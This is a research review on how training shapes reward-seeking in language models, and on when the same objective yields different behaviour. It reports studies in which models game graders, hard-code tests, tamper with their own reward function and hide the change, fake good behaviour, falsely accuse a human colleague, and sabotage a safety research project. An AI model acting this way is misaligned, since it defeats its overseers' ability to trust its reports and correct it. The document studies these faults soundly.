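These mixed results raise the question of when training should favor reward-seeking over narrower habits. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris address this with what they call a behavioral selection model. *Puria's Shortform* (2026) summarizes a closely related framework, in which a model starts with several possible motivations, each leading to behavior that earns some average reward. Training strengthens the motivations behind well-rewarded behavior and weakens the others, and what the model learns in one kind of task carries over to similar ones.

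On this view, a motivation's success depends on how common it was at the start, how much reward it earns and how widely it applies. Asking what the grader wants could help in every task, while a habit such as skipping difficult tests helps only in coding tasks that allow it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times weaker than the habit that works in each environment. Suppose also that a full training run multiplies the strength of any strategy that earns reward throughout by 10,000. If the run is divided equally among D environments, reward-seeking still grows by the full factor, but each local habit earns reward in only one of them and grows by 10,000^(1/D). So reward-seeking gains on the habits by:

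10,000 / 10,000^(1/D) = 10,000^(1 − 1/D)

With one environment, reward-seeking gains nothing and remains 1,000 times weaker than the local habit. With two, it gains a factor of 100, which leaves it 10 times weaker. With four, it is as strong as any local habit, and with ten it is about four times stronger. The total amount of training is the same each time. The example exaggerates the effect because it assumes that reward-seeking carries over perfectly between environments and that habits don't carry over at all.

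*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a more careful toy model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if training becomes diverse enough, even when it starts out much rarer. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it on several training setups. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training should favor strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

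Cotra put forward the idea in 2022, before the mathematics, writing that a model that asks how to maximize reward will probably do better than one that follows simple rules, and that its advantage grows the more often it meets unfamiliar situations. The critic conceded that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward in many settings, and each specialized habit only in its own. But the critic also noted that the same training selects just as strongly for models that simply do the rewarded activities.

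Doing what the user asked is also a strategy that works across environments, as long as the graders are reasonably accurate. If varied training made models more faithful to their users and no more attentive to their graders, the prediction about reward-seeking would be wrong, although the broader claim about general strategies would survive. A fair test would train copies of one model with equal compute, some on a few environments and others on many, and then compare their grader gaps. Researchers would have to say beforehand which general strategy they expect the models to learn, so that the result could prove them wrong. Comparing o3 with Olmo is no substitute for this test, because nobody held the amount of training or the starting model fixed.

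### How far the results favor either side

The o3 results favor Cotra's forecast that training on graded tasks would produce models that act on what their graders reward, even when they know that users or developers want something else. Late versions of o3 did this more than early ones. Those versions had no safety training, so they do not test her claim that simple safety measures would leave the incentive intact. Nothing measured so far tests her forecast of an eventual takeover.

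Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalizing the hacks a monitor catches can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses, much as Cotra expected. Their alternative confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, then deletes those parameters after training. In small models, this also prevented some hacks that the monitor could not detect. This result fits the critic's view that reward builds up particular routines, but deleting the parameters might equally remove a general tendency to seek reward.

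The critic has since withdrawn part of the 2022 argument, which assumed that a model would develop other goals before it had a concept of reward. Language models are trained on text about reward, graders and AI systems that chase high scores before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the first step. The critic now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because models may imitate the stereotype that clever AI systems pursue reward.

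The critic still maintains that training will not spontaneously produce a model that pursues the reward signal itself. On this view, writing code that recognizes test inputs is an unintended solution to a task, and is little evidence about whether the model pursues reward. In Anthropic's 2024 demonstration, models altered their own reward function in well under 1% of trials. The o3 results don't meet the critic's criteria either, because choosing a coding style to please a grader does not interfere with the grading. Other researchers have questioned how much this distinction matters, since a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite. A model that serves its grader and ignores a user's instructions is a problem for that user whether or not it interferes with the grading.

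The dispute comes more from assumptions about the model that training starts with than from the training objective. The critic argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. On that account, a robot that knows nothing about reward would learn little reward-seeking, but a language model that already reasons about graders could learn a good deal of it.

### The five questions for reward-seeking

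1. When did someone first publish the explanation? Cotra published the full argument in July 2022, after a sketch in 2021. The opposing argument also dates from 2022, and its author has since revised it.
2. When did someone first report the behavior? Højmark and colleagues published their measurements across a training run in July 2026. They cite earlier reports of models reasoning about their graders.
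3. How specific was the forecast? Cotra described the behavior and the abilities it requires but gave no rates. The critic later set a numerical threshold for being wrong. The 2026 prediction about varied training gives a direction but not a size.
4. Did the training objective carry the inference? Not by itself, since the two sides drew different forecasts from the same kind of training. The answer also depends on what a model knows about reward beforehand, how varied its tasks are and how often its graders err.
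5. What result would have counted against the explanation? A grader gap that stayed flat throughout o3's training would have counted against Cotra's side, and the null result for Olmo does so to a small extent. A model that reliably gave up its task to tamper with its reward, after ordinary training, would refute the critic.

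## Cases where the same reward produced different behavior

The argument over reward-seeking depended largely on what a model has learned before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers have studied such influences by keeping the training objective fixed, or nearly so, while varying the instructions in the training prompts, the documents used earlier in training, or the random seed (the number that determines a run's chance events). Each of these can change how the finished model behaves.

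### Asking for the fault during training

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small base model, Qwen 2 7B, on solutions to simple Python problems. Each prompt included one test, and every solution passed it by hard-coding a value. They trained some copies of the model on the plain prompts and others on prompts with an added instruction to write code that works only on the given test and fails on other inputs. Both groups were trained on the same solutions with the same objective, next-word prediction.

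Afterward the team removed the instruction and gave the models new problems, checking each solution against the visible test and two hidden ones. The copies trained with the instruction solved more problems and hard-coded less often than the copies trained without it. With two of the four instructions, they did better than the original model, although every solution they had trained on was a hack. The team suggests that the hacked solutions still taught correct syntax and how to follow instructions. Four unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the difference between training and test prompts does not alone explain the result.

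The sycophancy experiment used Gemma 2B and problems about greatest common divisors. In each training example, a user proposed a correct solution, and the answer praised the user, confirmed the solution and worked through the problem. None of these answers was sycophantic, since the user was right, but the model learned to confirm wrong solutions too. Telling the model during training that the user was correct usually made it less sycophantic, but slightly lowered its accuracy on these problems.

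The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Most instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not sycophancy.

A simplified calculation suggests why asking for a fault can prevent a model from learning it. Treat the hard-coded solution as a single choice to which the model gives probability p. The push that training exerts toward that choice is then proportional to 1 − p:

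without the instruction, p = 0.01: push = 0.99

with the instruction, p = 0.9: push = 0.1

If an instruction already makes the model hard-code, training has little left to change, so the instructions that elicit the most hard-coding before training should prevent it best. Wichers and colleagues proposed the same rule and checked it in five cases. In four, the correlation between how much an instruction elicited hard-coding and how well it prevented it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The rule failed for Qwen 2, where inoculation worked even though none of the instructions made the original model hard-code. This reasoning therefore can't be the whole explanation.

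### Misconduct that spread

Training can also produce misconduct that it never rewarded. In the demonstration mentioned earlier, from Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers rewarded a model for gaming a series of tasks. It began by echoing users' political views and later altered a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave it access to a version of its own training code, which they had never done during training. It altered its own reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven of those.

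The tampering rate was about 0.14%. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, where the same rate would have produced about 137 cases. Training away the sycophancy substantially reduced the tampering but did not end it, and ordinary harmlessness training made no significant difference. The researchers built the tasks to reward dishonesty and told the model that it was in training, so the study shows that sycophancy can spread to tampering but doesn't show that this is common.

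A more extreme case followed in February 2025. Owain Evans, who directs the nonprofit TruthfulAI, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that his team had fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant giving users code with security holes they had not asked for, without mentioning them. In unrelated conversations, the model then deceived people, gave malicious advice and sometimes praised Nazis. Researchers call broad misconduct that results from training on a narrow fault "emergent misalignment".

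The misconduct disappeared when the team used secure code. It also mostly disappeared when users had requested the insecure code, for example for a computer security class. The objective was to imitate insecure code whether or not users had requested it, and the reason for writing the code accounted for most of the difference in behavior.

Evans's partial explanation is that an assistant that sabotages Python code but is otherwise kind and honest is rarer in pretraining text than a generally malicious one, so a model trained on examples of sabotage may move toward the malicious character. If the user asked for the security holes, the examples are not evidence that the assistant is malicious. Evans offered this explanation after the behavior was seen, and says the phenomenon is not fully understood.

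Before publishing, Evans's team asked a small group of people to predict the result without revealing it, and the group did not expect it. Evans also knows of no earlier theory or argument that predicted it. A small survey cannot show that nobody could have foreseen the result, but unlike most evidence about what researchers expected, this one recorded people's predictions before they knew the result. The 2024 experiment was a precedent, though it involved reinforcement learning and progressively worse forms of cheating.

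The effect is also less uniform than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early avoided it in most cases.

### From hacked tests to sabotage

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research looked for the same kind of spread after reinforcement learning. They told models about hacks, either in the prompt or through documents added earlier in training, then trained them in coding environments from Anthropic's real training process, some of which let a model earn a high score by cheating. As the models learned to cheat, they also began to cooperate with malicious actors, reason about harmful goals and fake good behavior. While working as a coding assistant, one model tried to sabotage a safety research project.

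By then, a forecaster could have extrapolated to sabotage from emergent misalignment, which another team had already found after fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking. Knowing that training rewarded passing tests would not have been enough to forecast sabotage.

The most reliable remedy was an inoculation prompt that presented hacking as acceptable during training. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) repeated the comparison with Llama 3.3 70B and 103 programming problems adapted from ImpossibleBench, all with deliberately wrong tests. They combined ten measures of misconduct into one score. One measure came from a test in which a trading assistant could benefit by falsely accusing a human colleague of a violation. Across five runs without inoculation, models that had learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculated models also learned to hack, but they scored close to models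 that had never learned to.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports less consistent results with four other open models. Most runs produced hacking when the prompt described the hacks, but the overall rate of misconduct was only 4–6% even in the runs with the most egregious cases, and inoculation had no measurable benefit. The two studies used different models, problems and measures, so they do not show which difference mattered.

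Golechha and colleagues also trained each model twice on the same documents and tasks, with different random seeds. One copy of Olmo 7B framed its human colleague in 65% of trials and the other in 39%, so knowing the reward, the data and the prompts would not have been enough to predict the rate for each copy.

### Documents about reward hacking

Training text can affect a model's behavior without containing examples of misconduct. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues continued the pretraining of several Anthropic models using two sets of invented documents, neither of which contained demonstrations of reward hacking. One set said that Claude often games its rewards, and the other said that it never does.

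On tasks written to tempt a model into gaming them, the largest model's rate of gaming them rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set and fell to 3.5% with the second. The first set did not raise the rate in one of the smaller models.

The team then gave three copies of a Haiku model identical reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers. The copy trained on documents about reward hacking tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for the copy with no added documents and 0.01% for the copy trained on documents making the opposite claim. More realistic post-training removed this difference and weakened the other differences.

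In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving recipes higher scores for containing chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 as real, and then trained it to exploit 47. The model also began to exploit the other five, although it was not rewarded for doing so.

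Marks and colleagues call this surprising. When they skipped the documents but kept the later training, the effect was much weaker. So the same rewards had different effects depending on what the model had already learned about reward models.

The training method mattered too. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result with Llama 3.3 70B. Although the documents were the same, models trained on pairs of high-reward and low-reward answers exploited the errors held out of training, while models trained only to imitate the high-reward answers did not.

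In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa and Khan found that if 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained reward hacking, the behavior could return during later reinforcement learning and spread to other kinds of task. A forecaster who examined only the final reward would not know about those examples.

### Forecasts that enter the training data

Developers train models on text collected online, including forecasts about AI. A forecast that AI systems will deceive their graders could therefore make a later model slightly more likely to do so. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

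In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They removed most text about AI from one model's data. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, describing AI systems behaving badly or well. Each test question offered an acceptable action and a harmful one. The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful action.

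| Training text | Questions matched by the added documents | Questions with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about harmful AI had a small effect, and only on questions about the scenarios they described. A model choosing at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so rates of 45% and 51% are both close to chance. Documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect and also changed answers to questions they did not cover.

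Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 to 18 percentage points, but forecasts may not account for the whole drop, because the filter flagged more than 9% of the pretraining text, including general discussion of AI and fiction about evil machines. It is also hard to infer the effect of any single forecast from the added documents, because Tice and colleagues generated thousands for each scenario.

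The effects changed after fine-tuning and preference training. The model that had trained on documents about harmful AI then chose harmful actions less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on examples of bad behavior may make that behavior easier to remove later.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a test closer to commercial practice. The team added 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, either all good or all bad, to the training of a model the size of o4-mini, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. The expected differences remained on Tice and colleagues' questions but were smaller. On agent tasks, which included programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating, the versions did not differ significantly on average. In conversations,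 both kinds of documents improved behavior by similar amounts, so their subject may have mattered more than what they predicted.

In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues report that two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values after training on different documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls the evidence on how well such effects survive post-training mixed.

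Self-fulfilling forecasts would complicate the scoring of predictions. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, seeing the behavior favored the theory three to one. Suppose that publishing the theory raises the behavior's probability by six points even if the theory is false, which is as much as the documents about harmful AI did. The ratio becomes:

0.9 / 0.36 = 2.5

A small effect like this would weaken the evidence but not make it worthless. If publication raised the probability to 0.6, the ratio would drop to 1.5. The oldest cases are unaffected, since GenProg did not learn from text and so could not have picked up a forecast about itself. The problem is most serious for forecasts about models that seek reward or deceive their graders, because those forecasts describe how an AI system will behave and people have discussed them widely online.

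### Would a complete description have been enough?

Someone who thinks behavior follows from training can reply that these experiments changed the training. The model also learns from the prompts and earlier documents, so a full description of its training should include them. On this view, the results are evidence only against forecasts made from the reward alone.

The reply is correct in principle. A description that included the random seed and the rest of the procedure would let a developer repeat the run and get much the same model. But the developer would then be observing the behavior rather than predicting it.

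Jose and Stastny had such a description and a plausible argument for it. They argued that inoculation worked when the prompt described hacking as acceptable, and that documents can give models beliefs that hold up under questioning, so documents describing hacking as acceptable should also work. They wrote about 56,000 of them, and the resulting model approved of hacking even under adversarial questioning. But after learning to hack, the models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, worse than every run without the documents.

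Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misconduct instead of breaking it. In a second experiment, they used documents to link hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, an association the model did not already have. This time, models that learned to hack shifted toward that preference. The contrast may help future forecasters, but Jose and Stastny acknowledge that it simplifies several factors, and they tested only one model.

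Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of forecasting in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and asked forecasters whether each of 16 faults, including sycophancy and reward hacking, would increase. They scored forecasters by how often they gave a higher probability to a case where the fault increased than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and leading language models that saw 100 training examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

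A purpose-built system scored 0.80 on stronger models and datasets it had not encountered before. It combined a language model's assessment of the data with the target model's existing rate of the fault and the rate at which that fault had emerged in earlier runs. Useful forecasts from training data are therefore possible, at least for supervised fine-tuning and faults measured by multiple-choice questions. But the system learned how to weigh these signals from the results of earlier training runs, so its success depends partly on extrapolating from those results.

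Forecasting the size of an effect is harder than forecasting its direction. A method described in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) correctly predicted an increase in an unintended behavior, which keyword and semantic checks of the data had missed. But on one task it forecast a rate of 23.2%, and the actual rate after training was 63.4%.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but differences in response length explained most of the apparent recovery. A complete description would have included those lengths, though a forecaster would have had little reason to single them out.

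People could have partly derived some of these results in advance. Wichers and colleagues' hypothesis gave the direction of the inoculation effect and a rough ranking of instructions, but it gave no reason to prefer "Behave" to "Respond". For emergent misalignment, the people surveyed did not predict even the direction correctly.

### The five questions for behavior that varied under the same objective

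1. When did someone first publish the explanation? Wichers and colleagues published their account of inoculation in October 2025, together with their results. The explanations of emergent misalignment are post hoc, and Evans knows of no earlier theory that predicted it.
2. When did someone first report the behavior? Anthropic reported that gaming could spread to reward tampering in June 2024. Emergent misalignment followed in February 2025, and its appearance after reinforcement learning in real coding environments in November 2025.
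3. How specific was the forecast? The inoculation hypothesis gave a direction and a ranking of instructions. By 2026, a purpose-built system could give useful probabilities for particular models, datasets and faults, but not reliable rates.
4. Did the training objective carry the inference? Not by itself, since behavior changed with the prompts, the earlier documents and even the random seed. The objective still mattered, as the comparison between preference training and imitation showed.
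5. What result would have counted against the explanation? Inoculation would have failed its test if instructions that brought out a fault more strongly had prevented it less. If behavior had stayed the same whenever the objective did, that would have counted against the broader claim that a forecaster needs to know more than the objective.
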